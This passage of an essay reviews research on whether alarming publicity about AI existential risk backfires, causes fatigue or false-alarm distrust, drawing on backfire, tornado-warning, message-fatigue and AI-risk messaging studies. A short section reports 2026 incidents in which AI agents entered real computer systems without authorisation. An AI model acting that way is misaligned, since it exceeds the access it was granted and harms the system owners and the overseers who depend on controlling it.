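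This wasn't backfire, because the balanced information did not argue for a conclusion. Nor does it show that anyone reasoned badly. The question was whether risks outweighed benefits, and people who care more about privacy than about stain-resistant clothing can read the same two paragraphs and give a different answer. (With only about 350 people in the smaller group, each combination of values had fewer than 100 people in it if they were evenly spread, so the exact size of the division is uncertain.)

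The experiment also suggests that publicity does not cause every division of this kind. Nanotechnology had no widely known equivalent of the Terminator and had hardly featured in party politics, yet people still divided after reading two sober paragraphs. People who had never heard of AI risk might also divide over Carlsmith's paper, so division alone would not show that earlier headlines had made things worse.

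According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, Hart and Nisbet reported in 2012 that a message about climate change backfired, but only among Republicans. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes such a finding: information about the possible health effects of climate change made Republicans less supportive of policies to limit it. The outcome was policy support, so these Republicans may have believed the information and still disliked the policies.

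Other climate research is less consistent. Some experiments have found that telling people about the scientific consensus makes strong supporters of free markets more doubtful, while Nyhan cites research in which the same kind of message increases belief. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found some signs that an environmental message backfired on the left by reducing people's intentions to act. It mentions unreliable measurement and participants guessing what the researchers wanted as possible reasons. If messages backfire with different groups in different experiments, advocates can't do much to plan for it.

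### Early opinions and later facts

People who worry about idea inoculation fear that an opinion formed from a headline will affect how someone reads everything else on the subject. A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show this effect in opinions about the death penalty. Supporters and opponents read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both sides reported becoming more convinced of their original views.

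Guess and Coppock updated the original materials for their third experiment. They gave some people two reports that the death penalty deters crime, some two reports that it increases crime, and others a mixture or inconclusive findings. Among people who read one report from each side, supporters of the death penalty rated its power to deter at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and opponents at about 2.5. Reading two reports that it deters crime, rather than two that it increases crime, raised the rating by about one point in both groups.

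The two sides disagreed as much as one would expect, but the same evidence moved them about equally. Their support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. That makes sense if many opponents object to executions for reasons unrelated to crime rates. Similarly, evidence that AI systems seek power might change what a reader expects to happen without changing her view on whether governments should halt AI research.

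People can rate an unwelcome argument as poor and still move towards its conclusion. Psychologists have often found that people judge evidence for their own side to be stronger. A reader who laughed at a headline about AI risk might later call Carlsmith's paper unconvincing, even though reading it raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 8%. Researchers who asked only for her opinion of the paper would miss that change and could wrongly conclude that the headline had closed her mind.

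There was some polarisation in the minimum wage experiment. People who watched one video from each side, both with older presenters, gave more widely spread answers than people who watched videos with no persuasive content. This could mean that some people moved the wrong way, or only that some moved further than others in the right direction. The spread of opinion did not reliably increase in the gun control or death penalty experiments.

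None of these experiments shows where the early opinions came from. Most of Guess and Coppock's participants had known about gun control and the death penalty for years before taking part. To find out whether crude publicity creates an opinion that affects how people interpret later facts, researchers would need a technology that participants have barely heard of, as nanotechnology was in 2006. They could randomly assign some people to read an alarming slogan about it, wait a week or two, and then give everyone the same detailed evidence. People who had seen the slogan might misread the evidence, discount it, or need less of it because they were already worried.

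### Fear and pressure

Warnings about AI can also put people off by being frightening or bossy. *Reactance* is psychologists' term for the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. A call to halt AI research obviously threatens researchers' freedom to do their work. Most newspaper readers have no such obvious freedom at stake, although someone who relies on a chatbot every day might feel a little reactance too.

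A fear appeal describes a danger to persuade people to act. According to one common theory, it works when people think they can do something about the danger. If they feel helpless, they may try to get rid of the fear instead, by deciding the danger isn't real or refusing to think about it. Unlike a measles poster that tells parents to vaccinate their children, a story about human extinction may not give readers anything they can do about the danger.

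Two of the studies above offer some evidence about fear, though neither involved a danger like this. In their first Iraq experiment, Nyhan and Reifler asked some students to describe how the thought of their own death made them feel and what they thought would happen to them physically as they died. The researchers expected that this might make people cling to their political beliefs, but it had no statistically significant effect on what students believed about Iraq's weapons or on how they responded to the correction. With only 130 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

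Vaccination again provides a second case. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment that had reported backfire, but asked several questions about each outcome and questioned people beforehand, immediately afterwards and a week later. It did not reproduce fear-driven backfire. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to warn the public about AI, but parents in such a study know exactly what the frightening message is meant to make them do, which may not be true of people hearing about AI risk.

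An experiment on AI could separate fear from helplessness by giving everyone the same frightening argument and telling only some people about a practical step, such as writing to a politician about a particular bill. If the argument lowered concern only among people who weren't told about the step, the problem would be helplessness. If adding a demand made people more hostile, reactance would be a better explanation. Fear could also cause avoidance, since someone who finds extinction upsetting could believe the argument and still stop reading.

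### Party labels

People respond differently to a party label than to an argument. Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from research on party cues, which has found that when people learn where a party stands on a policy, its supporters and opponents can move in opposite directions. A good argument and a politician's endorsement may therefore have opposite effects on the same reader, even in the same news story.

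*Processing political misinformation*, which studied responses to Donald Trump's claims, found that the source of an explanation mattered less than whether people supported whoever made the original claim. It also found no backfire in either of its two experiments. If AI risk works similarly, a person who first hears about it from a politician may judge it by what she thinks of him, and a proper explanation later from someone she likes better may not help much. Early publicity could then do lasting damage, though it would have the opposite effect among the politician's supporters.

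The meaning of a cue can also change after people have seen the publicity. When CBS News named Elon Musk in its headline about killer robots, he was best known for cars and rockets. In 2024 he spent heavily on Trump's presidential campaign. A reader who remembers the headline only as "something Musk said" might now accept or reject it because of his politics.

However, even a hostile cue does not always cause backfire. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment, telling people that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed weakened its average effect on them but did not reverse it.

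Trust in technology companies is harder to interpret than party affiliation. Under Kahan and colleagues' theory, people who distrust industry should readily believe that its products are dangerous. But some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies themselves. A person who distrusts them could conclude that AI must be dangerous because the companies are reckless, or that the danger must be hype because the companies are describing it. If distrustful people split evenly between these conclusions, a survey could find no relationship between trust and concern even though distrust had strongly affected their views.

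### Partisan sorting or resistance

Suppose a survey finds that supporters of one party worry about AI much more than supporters of the other, and that the gap has doubled in a year. Alarming publicity may have hardened the less worried party's supporters against the argument, but the cause could equally be partisan sorting, in which people adopt the position they associate with their party. Sorted voters may never have considered the argument, and it might still persuade them.

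The simplest way to tell the two apart is to randomly assign people in each party to read either the argument or something unrelated. If the parties start 20 points apart and the argument moves both by 10 points, they are sorted but equally open to persuasion, like the two sides in the death penalty experiment. If it moves one party by 10 points and the other by 2, the second party may be resisting the argument.

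That comparison can mislead, though, if researchers measure belief as a probability. Suppose supporters of one party give a 30% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger, and supporters of the other give 5%. Both groups then read the strong argument from the previous section, which multiplies a reader's odds by 4:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 30% | 63% | +33 points |
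| Second party | 5% | 17% | +12 points |
| Gap | 25 points | 46 points | +21 points |

The second party moves about a third as far, and the gap between the parties nearly doubles, even though both gave the argument exactly the same weight. The gap widened because they started with different views. Anyone who compared only the percentage points would wrongly conclude that the second party had resisted the argument. Comparing the change in odds avoids this mistake.

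Researchers could test for cues by attributing the same argument to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody. If the parties divide only when a senator is named, they are responding to the senator. If they divide even when nobody is named, as people did over nanotechnology, the argument probably conflicts with something one side values. Changing the recommendation could help to identify what that is. For example, individualists who reject an argument for a worldwide halt might accept the same argument if it recommended making companies pay for the damage their systems cause.

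To establish that earlier publicity was the cause, researchers would also have to show it to some people in each party first. They would run the first section's four-group experiment once in each party and compare the attenuation. That experiment needed about 4,900 people to detect attenuation of 4 points. Detecting a 4-point difference in attenuation between two parties would take about 19,600, because each of the eight groups would need twice as many people. An experiment with a few hundred participants could easily produce a striking result in one party by chance, as the first Iraq experiment may have done with its 33 conservatives.

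## Repeated warnings, false alarms and fatigue

Most of the experiments so far gave people a message once or twice. The woman with Carlsmith's paper may have seen dozens of headlines about AI risk over ten years, and she could shrug at the next one for different reasons. She might think the people behind these warnings keep getting it wrong, she might be sick of the subject, or she might already believe the warnings.

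Asking a reader only how worried she is wouldn't show whether she distrusts the usual sources, is sick of the subject, or already agrees. It would help to show her the same paper from somebody new to the debate. If she distrusts the usual sources, the paper should impress her more. If she is sick of the subject, she'll probably leave it unread whoever wrote it. If she already agrees, she may read it happily and finish as worried as she started.

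### Tornado warnings

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody helps when a real one comes. Researchers have looked for the same effect with tornado warnings in the United States, where about three-quarters of those issued by the National Weather Service are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. But the study had no data on how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain the result.

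Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado event what they had done in response. The odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in their county's false alarm ratio.

Most people in the survey thought false alarms were rare, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 64.8% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2. Once other factors were taken into account, a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. If false alarms make people stop listening to warnings, one would expect people to notice them. They may have learned to ignore sirens without knowing why, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey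 didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the result.

A larger project, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, where the average participant's county had a false alarm ratio of almost 90%. A county's ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice the false alarms.

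The field evidence therefore leaves it unclear how large the effect is, or even whether it exists. In both surveys, though, people thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. The Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, so residents have to notice for themselves. Failed warnings about AI may do more damage, because critics remind people of them.

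### Salting the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can choose how often the warnings fail. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine managing a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or save the money and risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students also got advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how high the chance had to be before it recommended salt. These are the results for students who received advice:

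| Chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights on which it recommended salt | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Share of those that were false alarms | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Students' trust, from 1 to 6 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| Compliance | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Compliance compares students' choices with those of students who got no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance rose and then fell. Students gave the 40% computer the highest trust ratings but followed its advice least. LeClerc suspected that they were reacting to the 11 freezing nights it had missed. An AI researcher who waits until she is sure before warning anyone also risks missing real dangers and making people less likely to follow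 her later warnings.

Lim and colleagues cite this research as evidence against a false alarm effect. One comparison fits that reading, since raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no reliable effect on trust or compliance among students who saw no probabilities. But compliance was lower with the computer that gave the most false alarms than with the 20% one, and trust varied with the false alarm rate overall. The rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what happens when nearly every warning is a false alarm.

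Some students also saw the probability of freezing, which helped more than reducing false alarms did. For the 20% computer, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, also recommends giving probabilities. This favours the full argument, because Carlsmith gives probabilities, unlike killer-robot headlines. But low probabilities can also make people complacent. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was roughly 17–23% and salting was still the better choice, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. Someone who reads that Carlsmith put the risk at 5% may decide she can ignore it.

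### When a warning counts as false

When the best advice in the road-salting experiment was to salt the roads, the temperature stayed above freezing 64% of the time. That advice was still right because a missed freeze cost five times as much as the salt. A warning about a disaster can likewise be justified even when the disaster is unlikely.

This also makes such a warning hard to check. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, another says 1%, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The reader should then put 48% on the first and 52% on the second, so she has learned almost nothing about which of them to believe. If the first forecaster had said 90% instead of 10%, her confidence in him should have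 fallen from 50% to about 9%.

The Weather Service can score its warnings because each one names a place and a time. A warning counts as a false alarm if the tornado touches down in the wrong county or an hour late. Carlsmith's first premise covers the period to 2070, so nobody can score his estimate soon. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act, but they give no date. If governments act and humanity survives, MIRI can credit the action while its critics argue that there was never any danger.

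Warnings of extinction are also unusual because nobody would be left to record that one was right. Anyone looking back will find only warnings that haven't come true, however well founded they were, so our survival is weak evidence against them.

Readers who remember TIME's 2023 cover about the end of humanity may decide the warning was wrong because humanity is still here, even though the cover gave no date. A better objection is that people have little reason to trust a warning that can't be proved wrong for decades. Advocates could respond by predicting smaller events that people can check within a year or two, such as what AI systems will be able to do or how they will misbehave in tests. Some of those predictions would fail, but readers could compare the successes with the failures.

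### Message fatigue

*Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) defines message fatigue as feeling exhausted and bored by too many similar messages. A fatigued person may still believe the messages, unlike the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf".

Researchers developed a standard questionnaire for message fatigue and tested it on 412 people asked about safe-sex messages and 396 asked about anti-obesity messages. People with higher fatigue scores were more likely to avoid such messages and find them annoying. When the second group saw a new anti-obesity message, those with higher scores paid less attention to it, thought about it less carefully and argued against it more.

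A later experiment examined reactance (resistance to feeling pressured) in 312 American adults who were overweight or obese. Reactance helped explain why people who were tired of anti-obesity messages were less willing to follow the advice in a new one, but only for one of the four habits it recommended. Even that may overstate the problem for AI risk, because the participants had spent years hearing strangers tell them what to do about their bodies, and few people have had a similar experience with AI risk.

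The meta-analysis pooled 18 results covering 24,236 people. Fatigue had an average correlation of −0.25 with the outcomes the messages were meant to produce. That is modest, since fatigue would account for about 6% of the differences between people in those outcomes. The results varied widely, and the analysis mostly couldn't explain why.

It is also unclear what causes what, because most studies question people only once. Someone who dislikes vaccines may say she is tired of hearing about them because she dislikes them, however few messages she has seen. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, questioned 601 American adults about messages on COVID-19 and flu vaccines, then questioned 305 of them again. In the second round, people who reported more exposure also reported more fatigue. But people who had reported more exposure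 in the first round were less fatigued in the second, and so were people who had said they intended to look for more information. Perhaps people who are interested in a subject see more about it and tire of it less. About half of the participants did not return for the second survey, so perhaps the most fatigued people dropped out.

Someone who has stopped reading about climate change might be bored, feel helpless, think that earlier predictions failed, or have been convinced years ago and see no need for another article. Falling readership alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies. People sometimes cite "climate fatigue" as if it proved that the public tires of warnings about any long-running danger, but research on message fatigue has concentrated on health, especially COVID-19 and obesity, so it supports the idea of climate fatigue only indirectly.

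People can also tire of a subject through news that isn't meant to persuade them. Gurr and Metag (2023) study "issue fatigue", which comes from long exposure to news about one subject. This may be the more likely problem for AI. A person who reads every day about new chatbots, share prices and data centres could be sick of AI before she has read anything about extinction. She might then leave a friend's paper unread because it has "AI" in the title. Advocates would not prevent this by keeping quiet about the risk.

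### People who already know

Repeating a message may also seem to have stopped working because the message has already persuaded people. If participants in an experiment have already seen it outside the laboratory, seeing it again changes little, a problem political scientists call *pretreatment*.

Suppose a newspaper article about AI risk raises a reader's concern from 20 to 26 out of 100, and reading it a second time adds nothing. By the time researchers test the article, 80% of the public has read it. In the experiment, participants who read the article will average 26, and those who don't will average 24.8, because most of them are already at 26. The researchers will measure an effect of 1.2 points, although the article raised each reader's concern by 6 points the first time they read it.

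They will probably miss even that. If ratings vary as much as in the first section's example, an experiment needs about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, and about 6,800 per group for a 1.2-point effect. Researchers with 500 people in each group would most likely report that the article doesn't work.

Saturation would look like this in an experiment, and it is easy to mistake for resistance. Responses from the group that didn't read the article can help tell the two apart. If its members are already fairly worried and can explain the article's main points, they have probably already absorbed its arguments. If they are unworried and can't explain those points, or can explain them and say why they reject them, the cause is something other than saturation.

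Linos and Twist (2017), in *Diverse Pre-Treatment Effects in Survey Experiments*, found that pretreatment by earlier news coverage can lead researchers to overestimate the effect of a message as well as underestimate it. Overestimation might happen if, for example, a few sentences in a survey remind people of a long documentary they had half forgotten. Linos and Twist also found that clear information is more likely than unclear information to cause pretreatment, so the one-sentence statement on extinction may have had a stronger pretreatment effect than most coverage of AI risk, which has often been unclear.

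### GPT-2

Critics who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms often cite OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write more or less coherent paragraphs. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, written six months later, explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce convincing misinformation. OpenAI first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then larger ones. In its own six-month review, OpenAI said it planned to release the full version, with 1,558 million parameters, within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It had released the full model by November, according to RubicOnline (2026).

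On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had done this since GPT-2. Anthropic later released Mythos with added safeguards. In his post *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle", a routine he said went back to 2019.

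GPT-2 is a poor example of a false alarm, though. OpenAI thought misuse was possible but didn't forecast a disaster. It released the model in stages to check for misuse, and continued when it was satisfied. This was a precaution, like salting a road when there is a 20% chance of frost. A year with little misuse after the release wouldn't show that the caution was pointless, because OpenAI couldn't have known beforehand how much misuse there would be.

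Much of the alarm also came from outside OpenAI. RubicOnline quotes a Guardian headline from the time, "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse." OpenAI had been worried about fake news. Someone who remembers OpenAI wrongly predicting doom in 2019 may be remembering the headline. Publicity could be damaging in this way to the credibility of people who never made the claim.

The evidence behind the two decisions differed too. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that in 2019 some researchers thought OpenAI's caution was wise, while others dismissed it. It argues that there was real evidence in 2026, because Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. Scientific American reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but that some doubted the most alarming claims.

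These replies answer the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong, but they don't fully answer Marcus, who was questioning the companies' motives. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction without being asked. Some thought of a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that changed course, while 35.2% thought of it as a warning given without good reason. A reader who sees the GPT-2 warning as the second kind has some reason to distrust the next announcement from an AI company, but not to distrust Carlsmith.

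### After the incidents of 2026

Advocates had long warned that AI systems might do harmful things that nobody had authorised. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got into real computer systems without authorisation. This should count somewhat in favour of the people who had warned about it. An agent that breaks into a computer is evidence that developers can't reliably control what their systems do, but it is much weaker evidence that such systems could permanently disempower humanity.

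Suppose a reader gives each of Carlsmith's premises a 60% chance, which puts the combined probability of catastrophe at just under 5%. If the incidents lead her to raise the third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems, to 90%, the combined probability rises only to 7%. She might trust the warnings much more and still think catastrophe unlikely.

Some people became more suspicious instead. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, Thickstun argued that when OpenAI says how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is, and he mentioned GPT-2. A reader who agrees with him will doubt OpenAI's account of an incident for the same reason she doubts its warnings, so the account can't restore her trust in them. Amodei, by contrast, cited an incident at a competitor when he asked the industry to slow down. But these people have strong views about AI, so we can't infer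 from their reactions what an ordinary newspaper reader concluded.

Weather research is mixed on whether false alarms have a lasting effect. Trainor and colleagues found that people thought false alarms were rare, but the interviews took place shortly after severe storms, and the researchers noted that a recent event may have affected the answers. If so, one real tornado can make people forget many false alarms. A recent storm can't be the whole explanation, because Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of warnings, in surveys that didn't follow a particular storm. On the other hand, people who have received inaccurate forecasts continue to trust forecasts less even after they improve.

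Polls taken before and after the incidents could show whether concern rose, but not whether people now find earlier warnings more credible. To test this, researchers could show half of their participants an account of an incident, give everyone the 2023 open letter, and ask how credible they find it. They should also vary the source of the account. If it makes the letter more credible when it comes from the organisation whose computers the agents entered, but not when it comes from the company that built the agents, people have accepted that the danger is real but still don't trust the company.

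## Studies of AI-risk messages and the general public

The closest anyone has come to measuring how earlier exposure changes people's response to a full argument about AI risk is the survey that Kestin and Soares ran at Harvard in March 2026, before and after Soares's book talk. These are the changes in people's estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to how much they said they had already heard about the arguments:

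| Heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. The correlation between how much people had heard and how far they moved was −0.38, which is fairly strong for an opinion survey but is based on few people. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and in the middle of the scale a move to the next range counts as 20 points. The 12-point rise among people who had heard a little therefore comes from nine people who each moved up by about one range, and the fall among experts comes from two who moved down.

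Familiarity did not predict people's estimates before the event, which counts against simple saturation. Afterwards, those who had heard more tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). Overlap between what they had read and what Soares said can't easily explain this, since overlap should at worst leave their estimates equal to the newcomers'. At face value, the result suggests that prior exposure left people less persuaded overall than they would otherwise have been.

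There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a newcomer who does that is probably more worried than most newcomers. Suppose that typical people who know little about AI risk would put it at 20%, and that reading about it raises them to 50%. If only the most worried newcomers come to the talk, they might also arrive at 50%, which would hide the effect of the reading. The talk would then hardly move the readers, because they would already know Soares's arguments, while the newcomers, who are inclined to worry, would overtake them. This would be saturation even though both groups started at the same level.

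An estimate of 50% can also be either a guess or a considered judgment. The survey described the middle range as "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone who has no idea. Someone who settled on 50% after reading the arguments and objections has much less reason to change her mind. People who had heard only a little became more confident in their estimates by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience, which suggests that many of them had been guessing.

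Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. People may have judged how much they had known before by how new or surprising they found the talk. This could produce some of the correlation even if earlier exposure had no effect on anyone.

The study had no control group, and 40 people filled in the first survey but couldn't be matched to a second, so the results leave out anyone who was unimpressed and left early. Soares, who gave the talk and co-authored the study, had an obvious interest in finding that the talk persuaded people. He had less to gain from finding that it had little effect on those who already knew the arguments, so that result is harder to attribute to bias.

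A survey like this can detect backfire from a full argument if backfire is common, and here only 6 of the 89 people lowered their estimates. It can provide only weak evidence of attenuation or net loss, because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about AI risk before coming. It can't detect avoidance.

### Arguments with objections attached

Kestin spent much of the evening raising objections, and the audience still became more worried. In a small online poll, however, objections made participants less worried. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The poll had four rounds and about 570 American participants, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, then read one of eleven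 short arguments and estimated again.

When the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split that uneven would happen about once in 80 attempts. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

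The two versions ran in different rounds, so something else could have differed between them. But if the counterarguments were responsible, the result is less alarming for advocates than it sounds, because these arguments didn't reply to objections as a full argument would. Someone who reads a case for worrying followed by several unanswered reasons not to worry may reasonably finish less worried. One reader of the results suggested adding a response to each counterargument. Soares could respond to objections at Harvard, which may be why they weakened his case less there, though he also had an hour and a friendlier audience.

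The researchers also included a dummy argument in the poll. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might make a big contribution to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It came third from last at raising people's estimates, so changes in the estimates were a somewhat better guide than the ratings, but some of those changes were plainly noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions than people who typed a number, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. With 500 people, chance alone would also produce a split of 20% to 15% about 6 times in 100.

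The argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the one about music. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. But participants' average estimate before they read anything was 24%, and the median was 11%. A commenter suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If so, telling the public that experts are worried could raise concern, but could lower it if the message includes the experts' estimates.

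The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because technology moves too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, ranked lower. That fits Nielsen's suspicion that many people find the rogue-machine story implausible. But with about 45 people per argument, a repeat of the poll could easily produce a different order.

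Because each person read only one argument, the poll could detect backfire but none of the other outcomes.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger experiments, using material closer to publicity. The three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 British and American participants in total, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI.

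Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, with no sign of backfire. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

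There was also no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third and largest experiment, they thought present harms would matter more, by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

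A few headlines about AI existential risk probably don't distract ordinary readers from other problems, despite what people who dismiss the risk as a distraction claim. Attention to the risk could still distract politicians, who have limited time and can't pass every law at once.

These experiments are the best evidence so far on whether publicity about AI risk backfires, but the publicity they used was unusually polite. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what the headlines were about. This was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed much of the crudeness that people worry will cause idea inoculation.

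Hoes and Gilardi got their clearest result by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but they noticed a flaw in this wording. Someone who reads about extinction might give a higher rating because she now thinks AI is more powerful, even if she doesn't think a disaster is more likely. Karnofsky warned that believing AI is powerful could lead a person to want it sooner.

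These experiments had groups of hundreds of people, so they could detect quite small backfire effects from publicity. But no participants went on to read a full argument, so the experiments couldn't show whether the headlines changed how anyone would respond to one like Carlsmith's.

### Longer and more frightening texts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks", affects public perceptions of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting, they gave another 100 Americans a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. One passage compared the power that AI might soon have to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the 97 people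 who passed a reading test.

After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. People also became less confident that testing could make AI systems safe, and the same ratio for that change was about 37. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to AI existential risk, which was whether humans might lose control of AI.

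Part of the reason may be that Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control before and after, to avoid repetition. If the later questions were easier or harder to agree with, that would hide a change of mind or make one appear where there was none. The questions about safety testing also changed, but the question about AI's effect on society stayed the same. Another 718 people answered the same surveys after reading neutral articles and would have made a useful comparison group, but the analysis of the Doomsday packet included only the people who had read it.

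People who read the doomsday coverage also used more human terms when asked to describe a conversation with a chatbot. This is a small piece of evidence that alarming coverage affects how people picture AI, as well as how much they worry about it. A reader who has started to picture AI as a creature with intentions might find Carlsmith's discussion of power-seeking easier to follow, or might be quicker to mistake it for a film plot.

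In the main experiment, describing AI in mechanical rather than human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions. Advocates who worry about whether a journalist wrote that an AI system "wants" something may be focusing on the wrong thing, at least when it comes to the immediate effect of one article.

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna compared frightening and hopeful articles about AI risk by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read different versions of an article explaining how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth read nothing. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

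The frightening article did the most to raise people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was about a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for regulation. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article helped people believe regulation would work, which fits the theory that fear persuades best when people think they can do something about the danger.

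In the dissertation's study, people found the frightening article less credible than the others, yet it worried them most. A reader could finish such an article more worried about AI and also more suspicious of people who write about it. A survey taken five minutes later would show only the worry. The suspicion might affect how she responds if she later reads a full argument such as Carlsmith's paper, but the dissertation didn't follow participants long enough to find out.

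The study offers the best evidence on avoidance, though that evidence isn't very good. Johanna asked people how likely they were to look for more information about AI risk and start a conversation about it in the next six months. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased these intentions, which is the opposite of what avoidance predicts. But people don't always do what they intend, and the study didn't measure behavior, such as how many people opened a paper they were offered.

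Johanna also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that since there was only one article of each kind, some difference between the articles other than fear or hope could explain the results.

### Real articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, has tested real articles and videos about AI risk. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first of these tests, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten articles or videos. One video, titled "I Tried To Warn You", was billed as Elon Musk's last warning, and in another the YouTube star PewDiePie said that we are all going to die. One of the articles, from Vox, made the case for worrying in 500 words.

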